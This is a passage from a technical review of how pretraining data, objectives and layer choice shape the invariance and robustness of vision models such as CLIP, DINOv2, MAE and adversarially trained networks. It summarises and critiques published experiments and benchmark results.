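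In two pairs of closely related models, the model with more extensive pretraining failed on fewer pictures. Two CLIP models of the same size, trained by the MetaCLIP method on 400 million and 2.5 billion images, failed on 27.1% and 24.3% of pictures. BEiTv2 failed on 25.4% without an extra stage of training on ImageNet-21k and 20.1% with it. Neither gain was uniform. The extra stage cut failures on objects pasted onto one kind of noisy background from 61% to 24%, but did not improve robustness to changes of hue. The larger MetaCLIP training set gave slightly worse results under two of the geometric patterns.

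The most robust network was the largest DINOv2 model, with a failure rate of 10.3%. The best models from Google's SigLIP family, which resembles CLIP, came close but were trained on roughly 155 times as many images. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2's success to careful selection of its 142 million training images, but the models also differ in training objective, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. The kind of selection does seem to matter. Among CLIP models of one size, a model trained on 2 billion images filtered for quality was more robust than the MetaCLIP models to colour changes but less robust to the heaviest masking. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

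More training data helped most with artistic renditions. Web collections already contain many paintings and drawings, so this test may not be much of a distribution shift for the largest models.

### Features that pretraining loses

Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) argue in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* that a network pretrained on a wide range of data will not have learned every feature a later task needs, even when that task was part of the pretraining data. People usually justify such broad pretraining by claiming that a network that has seen enough data will have learned those features.

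Their example is a network that can compute only two features, φ₁ and φ₂, and a dataset that mixes four small tasks. In the mixture, the positive examples lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the negative ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1). No straight line separates the two classes. The best linear classifier misclassifies the point with the fewest examples and gets the other three right, which requires only one feature. If the rarest point is (−1, 0), the rule "positive if φ₁ is above 0.5" is as accurate as any other linear classifier. Training tends to favour sparse solutions, which use few features, so the network keeps φ₁ and drops φ₂.

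One of the four tasks has positives at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and all its negatives, half of its examples, at (0, 1). φ₂ separates the two classes, since it is 1 for negatives and 0 for positives. A new linear classifier using only φ₁ gets at most three quarters of the examples right, because the negatives at 0 lie between the positives at −1 and 1, and no single threshold separates them. The pretraining data included this task, and even an unlimited amount of it would not have helped.

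One objection is that φ₁ still contains the answer, since a classifier that used its size and ignored its sign would solve all four tasks. Only a linear head loses the information. Yang and colleagues reply that fine-tuning usually changes the weights so little that the fine-tuned network is close to a linear combination of quantities the pretrained network already provides. This is reasonable for light fine-tuning on a small dataset but less so for long training. They acknowledge that the example also assumes the network cannot fit all of its pretraining data.

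One experiment compared two ways of using about the same amount of pretraining. One ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet for 450,000 steps, and five others were trained for 80,000 steps each from different random starting weights, with their representations then joined end to end. With linear probes, the five together scored slightly lower than the single network on ImageNet (77.8% against 78.4%), but higher on a dataset of plant and animal species (46.2% against 33.7%) and on CIFAR-100 (77.1% against 71.0%). Networks that saw the same images in a different order had therefore learned different features, which were redundant for ImageNet but useful on the other datasets. Part of the gain may come from the probe on five networks having five times as many parameters. An earlier experiment partly addresses this, since four joined ResNet-50s beat a single wider network with the same number of weights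 by 9 points on the species data.

A network that drops the feature φ₂ becomes invariant to every change in φ₂, including changes that the next task depends on. This is the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues traced to the training loss, except that the harm appears only when somebody adapts the network. It is compatible with the gains from scale, because a larger dataset can add useful features on average while any one network still misses some. Yang and colleagues tested accuracy on new tasks, but did not measure invariance or robustness to corrupted images.

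### Why released models can't settle the question

Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 networks. Those trained with ordinary labels used at most 14 million images each, while the contrastive ones used at least 400 million. The amount of data and the training objective therefore vary almost entirely together, so a line fitted through the points will include the objective's effect in the estimated effect of data.

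The 150 networks in the EI study have a similar problem. The group trained only on ImageNet includes small designs meant for phones, while the group trained on more data consists mostly of large ones. Many networks in the second group also take in pictures 384 or 512 pixels wide, instead of the usual 224. Djolonga and colleagues found that changing only the test resolution to a better-chosen one significantly raised a network's accuracy on ImageNet-A and on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects photographed at odd angles. Some of what looks like a benefit of pretraining could therefore come from larger pictures. The 150 networks are also not independent cases, since many are slight variations on one another.

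Comparing models with the same design helps, but released models that share a design usually differ in other ways. The two ResNet-50s that Ibrahim and colleagues compared came from different groups, and the one trained on less data had an improved training recipe. The two iBOT networks came from one group and used one method, but the measured effect of more data depended on whether the researchers probed or fine-tuned them.

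The same ambiguity affects the link between invariance and robustness. If large datasets separately made networks more accurate and more invariant, the two would rise together across released models even if neither affected the other. Results for CLIP suggest that they don't always rise together. Zimmerli and colleagues found that larger models within a family tended to fail less often, and that the smallest CLIP design did especially badly. Yet Liu and colleagues found that the larger CLIP models had less stable representations. The two teams used different edits and partly different models, so their findings don't directly contradict each other. Resolving the question would require training networks that differ only in their pretraining data.

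## How the pretraining objective changes invariance

Released networks differ in their training objective as well as in their data. The objective is the quantity that training reduces, such as the error in a predicted label or a reconstructed picture. It affects invariance by determining which inputs a network must respond to in the same way. Training pushes a network towards invariance to tilt if reducing the objective requires the same response to an upright terrier and a tilted one, and away from it if reducing the objective requires telling them apart. For many transformations the objective requires neither, and the result depends on which pictures the training set contains.

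### Which inputs count as the same

A network trained on class labels has to give every picture of a terrier the label "terrier", even though the pictures differ in pose, lighting and background. It can therefore lower its loss by ignoring whatever varies within the class. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, give this as the reason labelled training should favour features that stay stable across viewpoints and small geometric changes. However, this training encourages invariance only to the variation in the training pictures, and the features can still change as long as the label stays the same.

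Contrastive learning compares representations instead. SimCLR, a method from 2020, makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping, recolouring or mirroring it. If z is the representation of one copy and z⁺ that of the other copy of the same picture, the loss is

−log [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ_k exp(s(z, z_k)/τ) ].

Here s is cosine similarity, τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss, and the sum runs over z⁺ and the copies of all the other pictures in the batch. Training lowers the loss by raising s(z, z⁺), which pulls the two copies together, and by lowering the other similarities, which pushes different pictures apart. The researcher's list of alterations therefore works much like the set T in the definition of invariance. Training does not pull together copies of a picture that differ by a transformation missing from the list.

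DINO, a family of models from Meta, learns by self-distillation, in which a "student" network learns to match the outputs of a "teacher", a slowly changing copy of itself. According to Mason and colleagues, the student receives several altered views of a picture, while the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's, receives only the two largest crops. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's output whichever view it gets. The views differ by cropping, mirroring, colour changes, blur and solarisation (inverting the bright pixels), but not by rotation. DINOv2 and DINOv3 also apply a loss to individual patches of the picture, and DINOv3 adds a term called Gram anchoring, which keeps the pattern of similarities between patches from degrading during long training.

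CLIP uses the contrastive loss with a caption in place of the second copy, so a picture ends up close to its own caption and far from the captions of other pictures. SigLIP instead classifies each picture-caption pair separately as matching or not. These models need little augmentation, typically just random crops, so most of their invariance has to come from the captions.

Masked autoencoders (MAE) learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. A network can't correctly fill in the missing half of a tilted dog without encoding the tilt, so this objective favours representations that retain information about pose, colour and position.

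Even when an objective calls for an invariance, the network may not acquire much of it. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (Lilova, Bibo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Ofir Shifman and Yair Weiss in which a one-pixel shift changed the predictions of CLIP and DINOv2 in up to 40% of cases. Both models were trained on randomly cropped images, which show objects at many positions.

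### Mirror images and ships

Kvinge and colleagues measured how the pretraining objective affects invariance using G-EED, their score of how far the representations of an image's transformed copies lie from the average of those representations. They compared four released networks of the ResNet family. An ordinary ResNet-50 and a Big Transfer model (BiT), which had a larger training set, were trained with labels, while DINO and SimCLR were trained without them. The test used 100 random ImageNet pictures, and the only transformation was a mirror reflection. All four networks have representations of 2,048 numbers, which makes the scores easier to compare.

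SimCLR's features were clearly the most invariant, by both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. DINO's were less invariant than SimCLR's, and whether they were more invariant than those of the two networks trained with labels depended on the measure. Training without labels therefore did not by itself guarantee greater invariance. Kvinge and colleagues attribute SimCLR's result to its contrastive loss, which explicitly rewards similar representations for an image and its reflection.

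That is probably right, but mirroring is also a standard augmentation in labelled training and in DINO, so all four networks had probably seen reflected pictures. SimCLR differed in how its loss used them. The loss also pushes the representations of unrelated pictures apart, which lowers a normalised score even if a picture and its reflection come no closer together. And with only one network per method, differences in training recipe could account for some of the gap.

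The same team tested whether pretraining on labelled photographs helps with rotation invariance. They built a dataset of ships and boats in nine classes, cropped from overhead images. On it they trained four designs (AlexNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and LeViT-192), each five times from random weights and five times from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Every 200 steps, up to step 10,000, they measured how much the features deviated over eight rotations.

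The networks trained from scratch had more rotation-invariant features, although the pretrained ones tended to be slightly more accurate. The gap in invariance narrowed a little during training, since the pretrained networks became slightly more invariant and those trained from scratch slightly less. Adding mirror reflections to the rotations gave a similar pattern. The comparison was ambiguous when invariance was measured on the softmax outputs instead of the features.

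ImageNet's content is a plausible explanation. Its photographs show most objects in their usual orientation. Training on them does not push a network to develop features that stay the same when an image is turned upside down, and sensitivity to orientation may even help it. The pretrained networks thus began with features suited to upright objects and had to learn rotation invariance afterwards, because ships seen from above point in every direction. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that the networks trained from scratch learned crude rotation-invariant features early, then traded some of the invariance for features that separated the ship classes better.

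The pretrained networks were more accurate but less invariant to the transformation that mattered for the task. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that pretraining makes features more invariant in general. However, it covers only one dataset and one transformation, and the test doesn't separate the effect of ImageNet's orientation from that of its other properties.

### Adversarial training before transfer

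Adversarial training can serve as a pretraining method too. Salman and co-authors (2020), whose study Microsoft's *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning* summarises, trained ImageNet networks on the objective

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, L is the loss and y the correct label. For each picture x, an inner search finds the change δ, no longer than ε, that raises the loss the most, and the network then learns from the altered picture. Setting ε to 0 gives ordinary training. A larger ε demands invariance to larger changes.

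Adversarially trained networks transferred better to new tasks than ordinary ones, even though they are less accurate on ImageNet and higher ImageNet accuracy usually predicts better transfer. With frozen features and a new last layer, the best adversarially trained network beat the best ordinary one on 11 of 12 image classification datasets. The gap was widest on CIFAR-10 (95.5% against 81.3%) and CIFAR-100 (81.1% against 60.1%), and under one point on several others. After further training of the whole network, the adversarially trained ones still did better on 10 of 12 datasets, but mostly by about a point. They were also slightly better at object detection.

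Salman and co-authors leave open what causes the advantage. For CIFAR, one possible cause is that the pictures are only 32 pixels wide and look blurred when enlarged, which hurts a network less if it has learned not to rely on faint detail. The team found that resizing pictures affects the relation between robustness and transfer in ways they could not explain. The transfer results measure accuracy on ordinary test pictures from each new task, so they don't show that the robustness itself transferred. Invariance to small pixel changes also doesn't guarantee other invariances. In experiments by Kamath and colleagues, an adversarially trained network was no better on rotated pictures than an ordinary one.

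### DINO under rotation and from new viewpoints

Recent measurements on large released models seem to disagree about the DINO family. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026), DINOv2 looks the least invariant of four image encoders, but Lilova and colleagues rank DINOv3 first of seven models, with DINOv2 close behind.

Qiu and colleagues rotated printed English letters, handwritten English letters, and handwritten characters from 50 scripts, then computed the cosine similarity between the representations of the original and rotated images. They tested DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and the image encoder inside Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. All four gave high similarities for rotations up to about 30 degrees. At larger angles the similarities fell, most steeply for DINOv2 and especially on the printed letters, and less for SigLIP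 and the Qwen encoder.

The comparison has no normalising constants like C and M, so an encoder that represents all images of black strokes on white in nearly the same way would score high at every angle. Letters are also an awkward test because rotation can turn one into another. A Z on its side is an N, for example, so some of DINOv2's sensitivity to rotation may be useful.

Lilova and colleagues tested changes in camera angle rather than image rotation. They used photographs of objects in 15 categories, such as sofas, toy cows and broccoli, taken from angles between 0 and 90 degrees. A frozen encoder produced a representation of each patch in a photograph, and the researchers stored these representations with the correct labels. To outline the object in a photograph from a new angle, the method found the 30 most similar stored patches for each new patch and combined their labels. The score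 is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes, so 1 is perfect.

| Model | Four stored angles | One stored angle |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.564 | 0.481 |

With a single stored angle, the method has to recognise parts seen from up to 90 degrees away. DINOv3 and DINOv2 lost the least, about 0.035 each. Lilova and colleagues suggest that matching several views of the same picture gives the DINO models stable local features, while learning to match pictures with text weakens them. CLIP fits this explanation poorly, since it also learned from captions and did nearly as well as DINOv2. SigLIP2 scored worst even with four stored angles, and its relative decline with angle was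 fairly gentle, so its main problem was weak patch features in general. The differences between models ranked next to each other are also small compared with the spread across classes, which is about 0.13 to 0.17.

Most of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Qiu and colleagues used one representation for the whole image, while Lilova and colleagues used a separate one for each patch. Rotating a letter can greatly change the representation of the whole image, even if a patch on a toy cow's leg still resembles other leg patches. The patch test also requires only that the nearest stored patches belong to the right class, which can be true even if every representation has changed.

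Rotating a picture in its plane also differs from rotating an object out of the plane, towards or away from the camera. *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) tested how well a linear map accounts for the change in DINOv2's features under both kinds of rotation and under shifts of the picture. The score, R², is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a fit no better than always predicting the average. It was 0.71 to 0.80 for shifts, 0.43 to 0.45 for in-plane rotations, and 0.27 to 0.36 for out-of-plane rotations. When the test allowed only maps that preserve lengths and angles, in-plane rotations still scored above zero (0.17 to 0.31), but five of the six out-of-plane rotations scored below zero.

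DINOv2's similarity falls steeply as a letter turns, but the change is partly regular, so it is closer to a rough equivariance than to a loss of information. The paper attributes the contrast with three-dimensional rotations to their more complicated algebra. A simpler cause probably contributes too, since turning a terrier around reveals a side that the first picture doesn't show, and no map can recover that side from the picture.

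Models that produce one representation per image can also be tested for invariance to viewpoint. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on rendered household objects and real videos of everyday objects. It defined a view's instability as the average cosine distance between its representation and those of views from slightly different angles. The most unstable 3% of views for each model were either accidental or unusual. Accidental views hide an object's shape, as when a painting appears edge-on. The unusual views in the real videos were often upside-down objects or blurred frames. The researchers then trained a linear probe on each model's features to name the objects, and the table gives its accuracy for six of the models.

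| Model and what it learned from | Rendered, stable | Rendered, unusual | Real, stable | Real, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III (labels) | 91.4 | 73.0 | 96.1 | 74.6 |
| CLIP (captions) | 89.6 | 74.0 | 98.8 | 95.2 |
| SigLIP (captions) | 96.0 | 81.8 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| DINO (altered views) | 92.4 | 78.4 | 96.7 | 83.4 |
| DINOv2 (altered views) | 95.3 | 76.4 | 98.9 | 84.0 |
| MAE (hidden patches) | 94.0 | 89.7 | 94.0 | 90.3 |

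On the real objects, the two models trained on captions lost at most four points on unusual views, while the DINO models lost 13 to 15 and the model trained on labels lost 22. SigLIP's whole-image representation also held up better than DINOv2's in the letter experiment. The caption-trained models did not keep this advantage on the rendered objects, where only MAE lost little.

Several features of the study limit what can be concluded from these numbers about objectives. Each model had its own set of unusual views, and the sets barely overlapped, so the models were tested on mostly different images. The 3% threshold marks the same share of views as unstable for every model, so that share can't be used to rank them. The models also differed in size, with 878 million weights in the SigLIP model and 89 million in DINOv2. MAE's scores on stable views match to two decimal places across the two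 datasets, which may be a copying error. Accidental views hurt every model's performance, and at least some of that loss is unavoidable because the image lacks the necessary information.

### Keeping the pose

A network can also do well with rotated objects by encoding the rotation. Mason and colleagues tested this with a task adapted from a classic experiment on human perception. A classifier has to decide whether two pictures show the same object from different angles or an object and its mirror image. Features that are invariant to rotation and reflection would be useless here. The tasks used block figures, strings of text and tables with fruit on them, with 20,000 pairs for each variant. For every layer of each frozen model, the team averaged the patch representations and trained a small classifier on them.

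A vision transformer pretrained on labels did poorly compared with CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, as one would expect if training on labels encourages invariance to pose. CLIP was consistently strong, particularly with text. In the hardest variant, where block figures could turn freely, only the largest DINOv3 model succeeded, and only around layer 18. When the researchers turned a block figure through a full circle, the representations in the best layers of the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models traced a smooth loop, so the figure's angle could be read from the position on the loop. This equivariance shows that DINOv3's strength in the patch experiment does not come from discarding the viewpoint.

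MAE failed at every layer, which is evidence against the expectation that reconstructing images preserves pose, at least in a form that a small classifier can use.

Invariance can be a drawback when a language model attached to an image encoder has to detect a transformation. Qiu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B pairs of photographs, some of which showed the same picture rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The model named the main object correctly every time. But when asked whether rotating one picture could produce the other, it was right 59% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With characters from 50 scripts, it recognised only 2% of the rotated pairs. This may be because its encoder gave fairly similar representations to rotated characters. Similar representations help in naming a thing but give no direct evidence of how far it has turned. Qiu and colleagues conclude instead that the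 encoder has the useful signal and the language model loses it, but their test can't separate the two explanations.

### What captions leave out

In *Why I Wouldn't Trust OpenAI's CLIP to Drive My Car* (2021), Yarin Gal explains how captions could create invariance. Suppose two people post photographs of dogs, one with the dog on the left and one with it on the right, and both write "I took a picture of my dog". CLIP's loss pulls the representation of each picture towards that of its caption, and since the captions are the same, it also pulls the pictures' representations towards each other. The network becomes roughly invariant to the dog's position, although nobody specified that position should be ignored. Gal calls this a soft invariance, as opposed to a hard one guaranteed by the architecture. It holds only where the data supports it, so if no photograph shows a dog in the upper half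 of the frame, nothing would make the network invariant to that position.

The same mechanism can remove needed information. Many dashcam photographs might carry the caption "a black car in front of me", whether the traffic light is red or green. The loss then pulls their representations together, and the colour of the light fades from them. This is another case of excessive invariance, caused by how people write captions. Gal says that his group got very bad results when it tried to classify traffic lights with CLIP, but he gives no figures. He also concedes that the example is too simple, because some captions do mention the light and the learned representation is a compromise among all of them.

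Mason and colleagues, by contrast, observe that captions may include an object's orientation or the viewpoint. Matching pictures to captions should therefore make an encoder more likely to keep those cues. This might help explain why CLIP did better on mental rotation than the network trained on labels, since class labels don't specify pose. Mason and colleagues themselves attribute CLIP's strong results to its joint training on pictures and text, which gives it some ability to read.

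The two accounts describe the same mechanism acting on different captions, so which one applies depends on how often captions mention pose. Even if captions never mention it, the loss doesn't require complete invariance. A picture only has to be closer to its own caption than to the others, so some information about pose can survive without raising the loss much. Several of the results fit Gal's account. CLIP and SigLIP performed well on unusual views of real objects, and in the mental rotation study CLIP mostly lost the pose of blocks and fruit towards its last layers, where pictures are matched with captions. But CLIP kept information about whether text was rotated or mirrored up to the last layers. Captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, so training would favor reading those words, which requires detecting whether letters are mirrored.

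A controlled comparison by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Data or Language Supervision*, suggests the opposite. They trained CLIP and DINO from scratch with the same vision transformer design, for 20 passes over the same 10 million images. CLIP also had the captions. They then looked for pairs of images that one network represented as very similar (cosine similarity above 0.8) and the other as dissimilar (below 0.5). CLIP grouped images by the kind of object and by the text in them. DINO was more sensitive to colour and style but more invariant to changes of orientation.

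If captions generally taught invariance to pose, CLIP should have been more invariant than DINO. But the comparison covers only pairs on which the networks disagreed strongly, and "orientation" in web photographs is less precise than a measured rotation. DINO's training on mirrored views could also explain some of the difference, since mirroring turns an object facing left into one facing right. None of these studies changed the captions while keeping the pictures the same, so it remains uncertain how much pose information captions preserve.

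The objective made little difference to robustness in that comparison. With linear probes, CLIP and DINO scored 65.8% and 66.4% on ImageNet, and 53.0% and 53.5% on its re-collected test set. On a similar re-collection of CIFAR-10, DINO scored 86.0% and CLIP 82.8%. CLIP was far better at telling car models apart, with 74.7% accuracy against DINO's 54.1%. However, the robustness tests were mild, and accuracy on the re-collected ImageNet set closely follows accuracy on the original, so harder shifts might show a larger difference between the two models.

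### The last layer and the ones before it

Most of these comparisons use the last layer, where the objective acts most directly. In the mental rotation study, the middle layers usually contained more information about pose than the last layer. Two 2026 studies examine whether earlier layers are also more robust to shifted data.

Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained linear probes on every layer of a vision transformer with 86 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They used 11 datasets, including flowers, pets, sketches and corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. The last layers did well on datasets close to the pretraining data, but their accuracy fell as the gap widened, and the middle layers overtook them. Fine-tuning the network on each dataset made the last layer the best again. The researchers conclude that distribution shift, and not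 only the type of objective, explains why middle layers can be better. However, they measured the shift indirectly, ordering the datasets by the network's accuracy after fine-tuning, so a dataset that is merely difficult also counts as distant.

Accuracy also depended on where within a layer the representation was probed. Each transformer layer contains a small network that expands the representation to four times its length, applies a nonlinear function and compresses it again. With the best layer chosen in each case, probing the expanded representation gave 71.2% accuracy on images with motion blur, against 67.8% for the layer's normal output. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the normal output gave higher accuracy, at 92.1% against 85.3%.

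*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, covering 15 vision models and 18 datasets. It includes a cleaner test of shift, in which the probe is trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and tested on increasingly corrupted ones. The more severe the corruption, the earlier the best layer was, and the more accuracy it gained over the normal output of the last layer. Across all the datasets, though, the best place to probe was most often in the last layer, in the expanded numbers. The two studies built their representations differently. The smaller one used the transformer's summary position for the whole picture, while the larger one averaged over the patches, which may keep more of the detail in the last layer.

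Choosing the best location reduced errors by 15.7% for transformers trained on labels, 12.1% for DINOv2, 10.8% for AIMv2 (which learns to predict a picture piece by piece) and 7.6% for DINOv3. These are upper limits, because Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues picked each location by its accuracy on the test data. The reductions were smaller for families with more pretraining, and they suggest this is because more pretraining leaves fewer pictures unfamiliar. But the four families also differ in objective, design and data quality, so they describe the trend as observational.

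## Controlled experiments on data, diversity and invariance

Researchers who train the networks themselves can change one thing at a time. Suppose two networks have the same design and training recipe and are trained on the same objects, but the objects are tilted and blurred for one network and shrunk and recoloured for the other. If one network then handles tilted pictures better, the cause is either the transformations or chance, and repeating the experiment with new random starting weights shows how much chance contributes. Released models don't allow such a clean comparison. However, few teams can afford to train hundreds of large networks, so most of these experiments use small networks and simple, often artificial, pictures.

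### Matched and mismatched transformations

Speicher and colleagues directly tested whether invariance matters in pretraining. They used the images from their sensitivity measurements, which show cut-out objects on nature scenes. Each class is built from a single photograph of an object, so images in the same class differ only in the background and in how the object has been transformed.

In each run, the team drew 30 objects for pretraining, 30 others for a later target task, and two non-overlapping sets of three transformation types. They pretrained two networks on the same objects, applying the target task's transformations (for example rotation, blur and posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels) for the matched network and the other three for the mismatched network. They then froze both feature extractors and trained a new last layer on each for the target task. They repeated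 each experiment ten times with fresh draws.

To compare the effect of matching with the effects of other choices, they trained such pairs with 1,000 to 500,000 pretraining images, five network designs, and different sets of pretraining objects. These sets contained a third of the 30 target objects, all 30, all 30 plus 30 others, or 30 different objects.

All the networks did about equally well on their pretraining tasks, so their accuracy there could not have predicted how they would differ on the target task. On that task, even the worst matched network beat the best mismatched one, so pretraining on 1,000 pictures with the right transformations worked better than pretraining on 500,000 with the wrong ones. Only the choice of objects mattered nearly as much, and among the mismatched networks it made about as much difference as matching did.

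The design favours this result. The target task is to tell 30 fixed photographs apart under three transformations, so most of the difficulty comes from the transformations. Extra pretraining pictures also add little, since they only recombine the same objects, backgrounds and transformations. Because the new last layer was trained on transformed pictures, the experiment measures how useful the frozen features are for a task, not how robust they are to a shift that appears only at test time.

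Speicher and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, pretraining on half of the classes, testing on the other half and applying the transformations as augmentations. The matched networks did better again, mostly by 10 to 20 points, but the number of pretraining images now mattered at least as much as matching. A mismatched network with 4,500 images per class beat a matched one with 200, but not one with 1,000. On CIFAR-10, mismatched networks needed roughly 20 times as many images to make up for the wrong transformations.

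Speicher and colleagues attribute the change to natural variation in CIFAR. Its pictures of cars show many models, colours, angles and settings, which a network can treat much like transformations of a single car. More pictures per class add more of this variation, and so may teach invariances beyond those the researchers chose. Part of the benefit of more data would then come through invariance. This explanation is plausible, but the team couldn't measure invariance to these natural differences. The extra pictures may also have helped in other ways, such as by teaching the networks more features.

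### Learning to ignore what a later task needs

The same team showed that pretraining can also teach a harmful invariance. They pasted small pictures of ten objects, unrelated to the photograph's class, at random positions onto CIFAR-10 photographs. They then pretrained networks to name either the photograph's class or the object, froze the features, and trained new last layers for both tasks. The table gives accuracy on photographs with pasted objects, where guessing scores 0.10. The last two columns give the sensitivity of the features to swapping the photograph and the object, respectively.

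| Pretraining pictures | Pretraining task | Accuracy, photograph | Accuracy, object | Sensitivity, photograph | Sensitivity, object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | Name the photograph | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Photographs with objects | Name the photograph | 0.97 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Photographs with objects | Name the object | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Objects on black | Name the object | 0.28 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

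A classifier built on the features of a network trained without the pasted objects identified them 56% of the time. Accuracy was only 15% for a network trained with the objects present but irrelevant to its task. Training with the objects improved the second network's performance on its own task (0.97 against 0.89). Its features still held some information about the objects, since a new last layer could tell all ten apart on a plain black background.

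Speicher and colleagues attribute the low sensitivities to learned invariance. This is convincing for the two networks pretrained on photographs with objects, but it can't explain the last row, where the network had learned to name the objects and still had a sensitivity of only 0.11 to them. The photographs were new to that network and probably changed its features so much that swapping an object had little effect by comparison. A low sensitivity on unfamiliar pictures can thus result from a large response to something else.

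Two follow-up experiments varied the pasted objects gradually. In the first, the objects agreed with the photograph's class increasingly often. The more an object revealed about the class, the better the features encoded it, while accuracy on the photographs stayed about constant. That accuracy dropped only when the agreement was perfect, because the network could then rely on the object alone. In the second, the objects stayed uninformative but appeared on a growing share of the photographs. Accuracy at naming them dropped quickly as soon as any were present. A network therefore seems to become invariant to variation that it sees in training but cannot use. Speicher and colleagues point out that an adversary could exploit this to spoil a model for a chosen task, and that a developer could use it to make a model harder to adapt to harmful tasks.

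### Carrying learned invariance to new pictures

A pretrained network is useful only if its invariances hold for pictures unlike those it trained on. Speicher and colleagues tested whether they do, using the 18 networks that had each trained on one transformation. The table shows the networks' average sensitivity on increasingly unfamiliar pictures, where lower sensitivity means greater invariance.

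| Transformation tested | Training objects | New objects | Random patterns | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one the network trained on | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| The other 17 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Any, after training without transformations | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The invariance carried over almost completely to new objects. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with transformations scored only 0.07 below those trained without them, compared with 0.25 below on the original objects. Three other network designs kept somewhat more invariance, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.17 on CIFAR-10. Speicher and colleagues describe this as a medium to high degree of invariance, which seems generous for the photographs, given that the scores also varied a good deal between transformations.

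Networks trained only on patches of random pixels, transformed in the same ways, did about as well on CIFAR as networks trained on pictures of objects (0.39 and 0.36 on the two datasets). The content of the training images hardly mattered for this kind of invariance, as long as the images included the transformation.

The team pretrained networks on nested sets of one to eight transformation types and tested each on all eight sets. Having more invariances than a task needed did not reduce accuracy. Networks that had seen at least the required transformations reached almost 100%, while accuracy dropped quickly when any were missing. The team suggests that pretraining on ImageNet often works for this reason, since ordinary photographs and augmentation together may teach a broad set of invariances. Extra invariance did hurt in the pasted-object experiment, because the networks had become invariant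 to information that the new task required.

Shifting an object within the picture is the best-studied case. Convolutional networks apply the same feature detectors at every position, but this does not make them invariant to shifts, as many people assume. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) trained networks on small items that always sat at the left edge of a large black canvas, then tested them on the same items elsewhere. Of the ordinary designs without pretraining, only DenseNet-121 performed well. VGG16 recognised 5% of handwritten letters across the canvas, barely above the 3.8% expected from guessing. With ImageNet pretraining, VGG16 recognised 84%.

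They suspected that random cropping during ImageNet pretraining had shown the networks objects in many positions. To check, they replaced ImageNet with simple datasets, such as handwritten digits, whose items appeared all over the canvas. They measured invariance by

I = (T − U) / (1 − U),

where T is the average cosine similarity between the representations of an item and its shifted copy, and U is that between different items. If T is 0.9 and U is 0.5, I is 0.8. Unlike sensitivity, a higher value means more invariance. Without training, I was below 0.2 in almost all cases. After pretraining on shifted items it averaged 0.83 on datasets that the networks had never seen, though further training on items in one position then reduced it.

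Biscione and Bowers extended their result to rotation, size, brightness, contrast and viewpoint in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021). Networks trained on transformed 3D objects became strongly invariant on new classes of object, even with as few as 50 training objects from ten classes. Viewpoint was the hardest transformation. One network, trained only to judge whether two pictures showed the same object, was right more than 90% of the time on new classes for every transformation except viewpoint. With real photographs in place of rendered objects, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for viewpoint and 4 for the other transformations.

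These studies needed untrained networks for comparison, because some invariance doesn't come from training. Without pretraining, VGG16 recognised shifted items 98% of the time once the team had added a layer that averages each feature over all positions. ResNet-50 already contains such a layer but did poorly, for reasons that remain unclear. This built-in invariance is also narrow. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), a similar averaging layer made networks more robust to shifts but not to rotation or changes of size. Preprocessing can also produce invariance that seems to come from training. According to *Attributing Preprocessing Invariance in Spectral Foundation Models* (2026), a fixed normalisation accounted for the apparent invariance of three pretrained systems for spectral data, and none of their trained encoders measurably improved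 on it.

### When only some classes vary

Most real image datasets have far more images of some classes than others. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022) points out that a network may then fail to learn invariances for the small classes, even if the dataset is large overall. Augmentation can't always help, since no simple operation replaces an object's background. Ideally, a network that has seen terriers in every kind of light would also recognise a rare breed in dim light.

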